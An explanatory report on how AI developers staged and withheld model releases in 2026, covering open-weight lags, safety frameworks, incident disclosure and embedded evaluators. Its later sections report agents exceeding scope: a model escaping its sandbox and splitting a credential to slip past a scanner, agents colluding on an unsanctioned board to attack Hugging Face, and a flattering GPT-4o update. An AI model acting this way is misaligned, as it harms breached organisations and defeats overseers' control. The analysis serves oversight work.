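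The rollout began two days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organisations would get access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to give more people access, with looser cyber safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. In November, Anthropic listed a "GPT-6 Cyber" in a comparison of models, so OpenAI had apparently adopted a pairing much like Fable and Mythos.

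The rollout began less than four weeks after OpenAI's warning. That wasn't necessarily reckless, since OpenAI could hold back one capability and release the rest, which it couldn't do with GPT-2's weights. But it meant the safeguards had to work from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside its permitted targets, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. The test doesn't show how often the public version would do the same with its classifiers on.

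On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By then OpenAI had also paused some training after incidents involving its agents. Developers in the earlier cases mostly worried about what users would do with a model, but the problem here was what the model did by itself, which checking customers' identities wouldn't fix. To judge whether OpenAI was right to wait, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope, on what tasks, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

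### Google, Meta and Mistral

During 2026, developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic also began restricting access to new models at first. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Mistral, a French developer known for open weights, offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through an interface before releasing its weights. Such a preview works as a staged release, although it may also just be a way to attract customers early.

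Meta was known for its downloadable Llama models. In April 2026 it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, the first model from a reorganised team under Alexandr Wang, and in August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models at the time of the August release. A month later he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

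| Model | Who got it first | What the developer held back | Could the developer still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Anyone, for the smallest version | Larger versions, for up to nine months | No, once each version was out |
| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers | Weights, from everyone else | No, after the leak |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Anyone | Nothing, after a delay for tests | No |
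| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Selected defenders | General access | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | General users | Help with risky cyber and biology tasks | Yes, and it did for 18 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Selected organisations, then paying users | Advanced cyber capabilities | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | No public release in October as planned | The whole model | It stopped before release |
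| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | A restricted group | General access | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Anyone | Nothing, once the weights were public | No |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Users of the preview | Weights, during the preview | Only until the weights are out |

### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

If a developer holds back a model and nothing bad happens, supporters of the decision can say the caution worked, and critics can say there was never any danger. Both explanations fit the outcome, so we can't tell which is right without knowing what would have happened if the developer had released the model immediately.

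A small calculation shows how little the quiet adds. Say that someone starts out thinking there's a 30% chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause serious harm if released. If it's dangerous, withholding it still has a 95% chance of producing a quiet year. If it's harmless, the year is certain to be quiet. After a quiet year, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.289

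or about 29%, almost exactly where it began. Now suppose the developer releases the model fully, and a dangerous model would cause harm that people notice 80% of the time. A quiet year then brings the estimate down to about 8%. If people would notice only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 26%. Quiet after a full release can therefore be good evidence that a model is safe, but only if someone is watching closely enough to spot the harm.

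The outcome for GPT-2 somewhat favours the critics, since the full model eventually came out and no disaster followed, but it doesn't fully vindicate them. OpenAI couldn't see most uses of the model, and the nine months of publicity may have made people more sceptical of what they read, as Zhang wanted. The decision also has to be judged on what OpenAI knew in February 2019.

A better record would start with a forecast, written before the decision, of who might cause which harm, how often and by when. Clark said people predict these things badly, so the forecast would often be wrong, but having it in writing would stop both sides from adjusting their claims afterwards. The developer should also log when outsiders first get a similar model. If harm doesn't rise after that date, withholding the original probably wasn't preventing much.

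Someone also has to measure how well the monitoring works. A developer could hire testers to misuse the model without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team catches. A month with few detections would suggest little misuse if the team had caught 18 of 20 testers, but not if it had caught only 4. For a defender-first programme, the record should include how many flaws the partners fixed and when users installed the fixes.

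The strongest evidence would come from a comparison group. If 300 equally suitable organisations apply for early access and there's room for 150, the developer could draw lots and compare how many serious flaws each group has fixed after three months. This would measure how much early access helps defenders. Nobody should run the same experiment with likely attackers, so researchers will have to use simulated attacks and observations of what people do when a substitute appears to estimate how much harm withholding a model prevents.

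## Measurements of open-weight models after release

A developer that withholds a model needs some idea of how soon people will be able to download a similar one. Researchers estimate this by measuring how long open-weight models have taken to match earlier closed ones.

### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the index to find the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag is the time between the two dates, and it averaged four months.

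Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so by the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi passed this test against every model before Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, but failed it against Opus, its lag would be two and a half months.

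This rule favors open models. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A model with few benchmark results can also seem closer to the leading models because its score is less certain.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The longer lag in its later estimate is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the average gap rose only from about 7 points to 8, and the later figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Points also don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

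Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and closed developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

### Different tests, different lags

How far open-weight models appear to lag behind the frontier also depends on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

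| Test | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch's furniture test | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
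| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

An open-weight model can lag closed models by only a few months and still be far behind in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

AISI's short tasks were 70 problems in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, and each model had five attempts per problem. The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

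Open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed, but Epoch's general gap has not. Both results can be right because they cover different skills and periods. Neither lag accounts for price. At advertised rates, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

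### How much time defenders get

Suppose a developer gives defenders a new closed model, and an open model matches it four months later. If defenders take an average of five months to fix each flaw and work at a constant rate, they will have fixed 1 - exp(-4/5), or 55%, of the flaws by then. If the open model takes seven months instead, they will have fixed 75%. If contracts and setup take up the first of the four months, they will have fixed only 45%.

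These lags measure how long open models took to match older closed ones, so a developer can't count on the next lag being exactly four months. AISI observed some of the largest jumps in its records when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and warned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Withholding a model might itself lengthen the lag, because rivals can't train on its answers if they can't use it.

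Competing open-weight developers can also release similarly capable models within weeks of each other. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM-5 came out 15 days apart in early 2026 and scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index. If either company had withheld its model, people could still have downloaded one nearly as good.

### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese developers' models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese total passed the American one in the summer of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for most of the Chinese downloads.

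These figures put China's share at about 56%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports only 17.1% for the most recent year it covers, though it also finds that China had passed the United States. The difference probably comes mainly from which models each study counts. Lambert and Brand tracked prominent language models and left out image generators and the models that software uses for search.

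Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. If a company's software tests fetch a model 20 times a day, they add 7,300 downloads a year, even if nobody uses the model. Another company might download the model once and serve 100,000 customers from its own copy. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems and think automated requests inflate the counts most for small models.

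Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, accounted for about 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as six rival organisations combined. Debates about release mostly concern much larger models, so total downloads are a poor guide to how widely dangerous capabilities have spread.

Derived models are better evidence that people have worked with a model, since someone has to adapt it and upload the result. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new derived models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. But the count depends on uploaders naming the original model, and it misses adapted models that are kept private. Spam can also distort it, as Lambert and Brand found for June 2024.

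Chinese models also lead on other measures, so automated downloads are unlikely to explain the whole lead. Results for individual families vary more between measures. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek was ahead of Qwen, while Meta's share of open-model use fell in a year from 37.4% to a recorded zero, which means only that no Meta model was among the month's ten most used open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers and found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7% of papers that used a single model family, although it had overtaken Mistral's models on Hugging Face.

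### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared a worst-case version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. On biology, they also compared the worst-case version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

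| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
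| Simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not tested |

OpenAI ran four more biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio. The worst-case version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them.

OpenAI didn't prepare worst-case versions of the other open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. An attacker with better data or tools might get more capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a good score on those doesn't prove that someone could cause harm.

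METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and didn't ask whether it should release the weights. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered five of its six urgent points settled, but OpenAI never published the scores that would make a model "High" risk, though it said it had set thresholds for biology in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the "High" threshold.

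Such results also depend on what attacker the tests assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this unstated, which makes their tests hard to compare. OpenAI did specify an attacker, a technically expert group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. METR notes that this description leaves out better-funded organisations, including a biology start-up that might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result.

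OpenAI had used o3 as a rough upper limit on what attackers could already get from closed models, but this comparison was soon out of date. On Epoch's index of general ability, gpt-oss scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3. By April 2026, less than nine months after the gpt-oss release, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

### Whether safeguards last

Safety training is the main safeguard that stays with a model after people download it, and it is often easy to undo. Tse and colleagues report that even well-meant retraining can weaken it. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of recent open models. People also share altered copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced 57% of the copies it found on Hugging Face to Western models and 38% to Chinese ones.

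Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data seems to last longer, because the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, though a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two findings are compatible, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts.

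Researchers can also overestimate a safeguard if they test it against too few kinds of attack. The framework by Tse and colleagues considers what a well-resourced attacker could turn a model into, where people will run it, and who might misuse it. A release exceeds the framework's threshold when these factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. The framework has no formula for this comparison, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

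It also bases the amount of testing on how far an open model lags behind the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort on weak models, but an open model that is a year behind might still be able to help someone carry out a serious attack.

### Harm traced to open models

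None of these studies counts the harm that people have done with open-weight models, and developers can't monitor the copies that people download. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, checking altered copies that people share publicly, and pooling reports of incidents. These methods could reveal new kinds of misuse, but not how common misuse is.

Incident reports will tend to miss open models more often than hosted ones. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones. If investigators identify the model in 60 of the first group from company records, and in 5 of the second from seized computers, hosted models will appear to be responsible for 92% of the attacks with a known model, although the true share is half. To correct this, investigators would need to know how often they fail to identify each kind of model.

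The benefits of open-weight models are also hard to count, because a use may become public only if the user discloses it. For example, we know that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the break-in of July 2026 only because the company chose to describe it.

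## Deployment rules compared with what developers did

When a developer keeps a model on its own computers, its deployment protocol can cover what happens after release as well as before. A full protocol has seven steps:

1. *Tests against stated thresholds.* The developer decides which results would count as dangerous, then measures the model.
2. *Sign-off.* A named person or committee reads the results and approves the launch, delays it or asks for more safeguards.
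3. *Access limits.* The developer chooses who gets the model and which abilities to block.
4. *Usage policy.* Customers agree not to use the model for purposes such as fraud or making weapons.
5. *Monitoring.* Software and staff look for misuse, and for harmful actions by the model itself.
6. *Incident reporting.* The developer tells the people affected, and sometimes the authorities or the public.
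7. *Rollback.* The developer restores an older version or cuts off access.

Measurement error makes thresholds hard to apply. If a developer sets a limit of 50% on a set of hacking tasks and a model solves 44 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 54%, so the model's true success rate may be over the limit. A careful protocol specifies whether to compare the measured score or the top of the interval with the limit.

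OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, use levels such as "High" and "Critical" for each type of risk. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but found that none reached High for AI self-improvement. The framework doesn't always determine who gets access, as the US government's request to limit GPT-5.6 showed.

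### From advice to thresholds

OpenAI's early rules grew out of experience with customers. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse of its API often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had worried a good deal about disinformation, but the actual cases included spam for dubious medical products.

Three months later, Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs published their *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022). They advised developers to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and consult widely. They recommended usage guidelines, content filters, monitoring and thorough evaluation. They also wanted developers to hold data vendors to clear standards, such as letting labellers opt out of a task. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, Google Cloud Platform and two university research centres supported the recommendation.

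This advice set no thresholds, so it was nearly impossible to break. Developers could claim to have evaluated their models whether they ran one test or a hundred. According to AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models*, the companies based the advice on selling access through an API and expected it to change significantly.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the protections needed at each level of model capability and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Other developers wrote similar policies, which became known as frontier safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

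Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies, universities and charities, recommended testing frontier models internally and through limited outside releases, but described this safeguard as emerging and less explored.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy on AI safety with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards, and instead provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that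 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is roughly that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful developers will still build the dangerous models. This assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response, and that the company is more careful than they are. Every competing company can make the same argument about itself. If they all accept it, none of them will pause, even if each would prefer that they all did.

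People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an insider, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken. The insider seems right about what the policy said. Still, a pledge to pause is useful to outsiders mainly because they expect the developer to keep it even when pausing would be a serious disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew its pledge because competition had made pausing a serious disadvantage.

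Frequent revisions also make it harder to check whether developers followed their own rules. The changelog in Anthropic's version 3.4 lists four updates between 2 April and 8 July 2026, so anyone checking a launch has to find out which version applied that day.

The new policy gives outsiders more to examine. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating AI research. It published its original review, an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, and an appendix on the differences between the two reviews.

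### Scoring companies on their commitments

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, which means the other five averaged about 54%.

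As with Fairwork's ratings of platforms, a zero can mean either poor protection or a lack of public evidence. Scores based on public text can also be too high, because a company can publish an excellent rule and not follow it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade developers using public documents and the developers' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. No company got above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems far more capable than current ones.

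In July 2026, the two companies with the top grade both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This doesn't necessarily mean the grades were wrong, because developers with very capable models and relatively open reporting may have more incidents to disclose. But a grade based largely on documents is a poor guide to whether a company can keep an agent inside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it is supposed to stay.

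### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it ran before launch:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results were generally good |
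| Safety tests | They focused on malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

The experts' unease was the main warning, and OpenAI overruled it. Managers had good test results and happy users to weigh against a few people's impressions. OpenAI later called its decision "the wrong call".

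OpenAI said it had more or less followed its launch process. Its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the process didn't include a test for it. The failure was therefore mostly in the rules, and an auditor who checked only whether staff had completed each step might have approved the launch.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users, like paid raters, sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

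Small trials can also miss rare harms. If an update gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 20,000 conversations would contain about two cases on average, and has a 14% chance of containing none. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if each user had one conversation a week, the update would give dangerous advice about 50,000 times a week.

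Monitoring and rollback worked much better than the tests. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, explain even small updates, and let some users opt in to early trials. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative. That would make it harder to overrule testers next time, but outsiders can't tell how often testers' doubts have stopped a launch.

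### A model paused inside OpenAI

A model can also do damage before customers use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let a limited group of employees use it, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed.

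In one evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could post to GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

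In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. A filter that checks one action at a time may not flag either piece.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to keep following instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only "low-severity" cases.

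This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gave no catch rate, and it replayed situations it already knew about, so the result may not apply to new kinds of failure. OpenAI also decided what counted as low severity. It included a case where a model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments and failed, which another assessor might have rated as more severe.

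OpenAI added in its post that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it released in August, OpenAI found on the day of the post that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the post was about one model's internal use and the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation. But anyone who took the post as a description of OpenAI's control over its agents in general would have been badly misled.

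### Hugging Face, Medicare and the training pauses

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

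OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for stepping in quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Other cases then came to light, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Australian case involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

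| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Medicare | June 2026 | August | 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| Training agent reaches the internet | 20 September | The same day | By 25 September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to notice the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would help it notice sooner. OpenAI largely controlled how soon it warned Australia, although it may have needed some time to establish what had happened. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

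Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) states that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

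OpenAI's pauses were narrower than headlines suggested. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that smaller training runs, research and customer products continued.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

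One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February but hadn't released a new version, so users were still exposed.

These tests are better evidence than a promise because they turned up real flaws. But OpenAI designed them and decided when the results were good enough. It stated that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that takes more effort may exist. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that they had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told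 them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

### Counting incidents that companies report

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The first figure counts incidents and the second counts organisations, so they can't be compared directly.

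The number of incidents a company reports depends on more than how often its agents misbehave:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

A developer that has 100 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses all it detects will report 80. One that has 400, detects 20% and discloses half of those will report 40. The second developer looks twice as safe, although it has four times as many incidents. Reported counts can also jump when a developer starts searching its old records, as OpenAI did after July.

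Self-reports are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen, since companies have little reason to invent an embarrassing breach. They can explain the order of events and show which safeguard failed. They also give a minimum count, if the company defines an incident sensibly. To rank companies or tell whether agents are getting safer, we would need to know how many incidents the companies' monitors miss. Hindustan Times reports that companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

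### Outside evaluators

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester who sees only the model can't check, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of the model.

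For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI named four assessors a month later. One of them, Apollo Research, set out its conditions in *A Pilot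 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data and records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely with approved staff, and with others once OpenAI is involved |
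| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | Allowed | Allowed |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

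The other three have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

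Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. On the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, though Apollo is allowed to explain what it couldn't check, which makes the limits much easier to see.

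Outside assessors may also learn less from the access they are promised if employees are afraid to talk to them. Before it named the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this.

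Some of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and that those in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. It is also unclear who should pay for evaluations, since an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticise it.

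Even a free and well-funded evaluator may change little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims that outsiders can try to disprove. For example, an evaluator could test the claim "Our monitor covers every internal agent" by starting an agent and checking whether the monitor records it.

### Legal checks

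A developer can end an outside evaluation that it agreed to voluntarily, but it can't end a regulator's oversight. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

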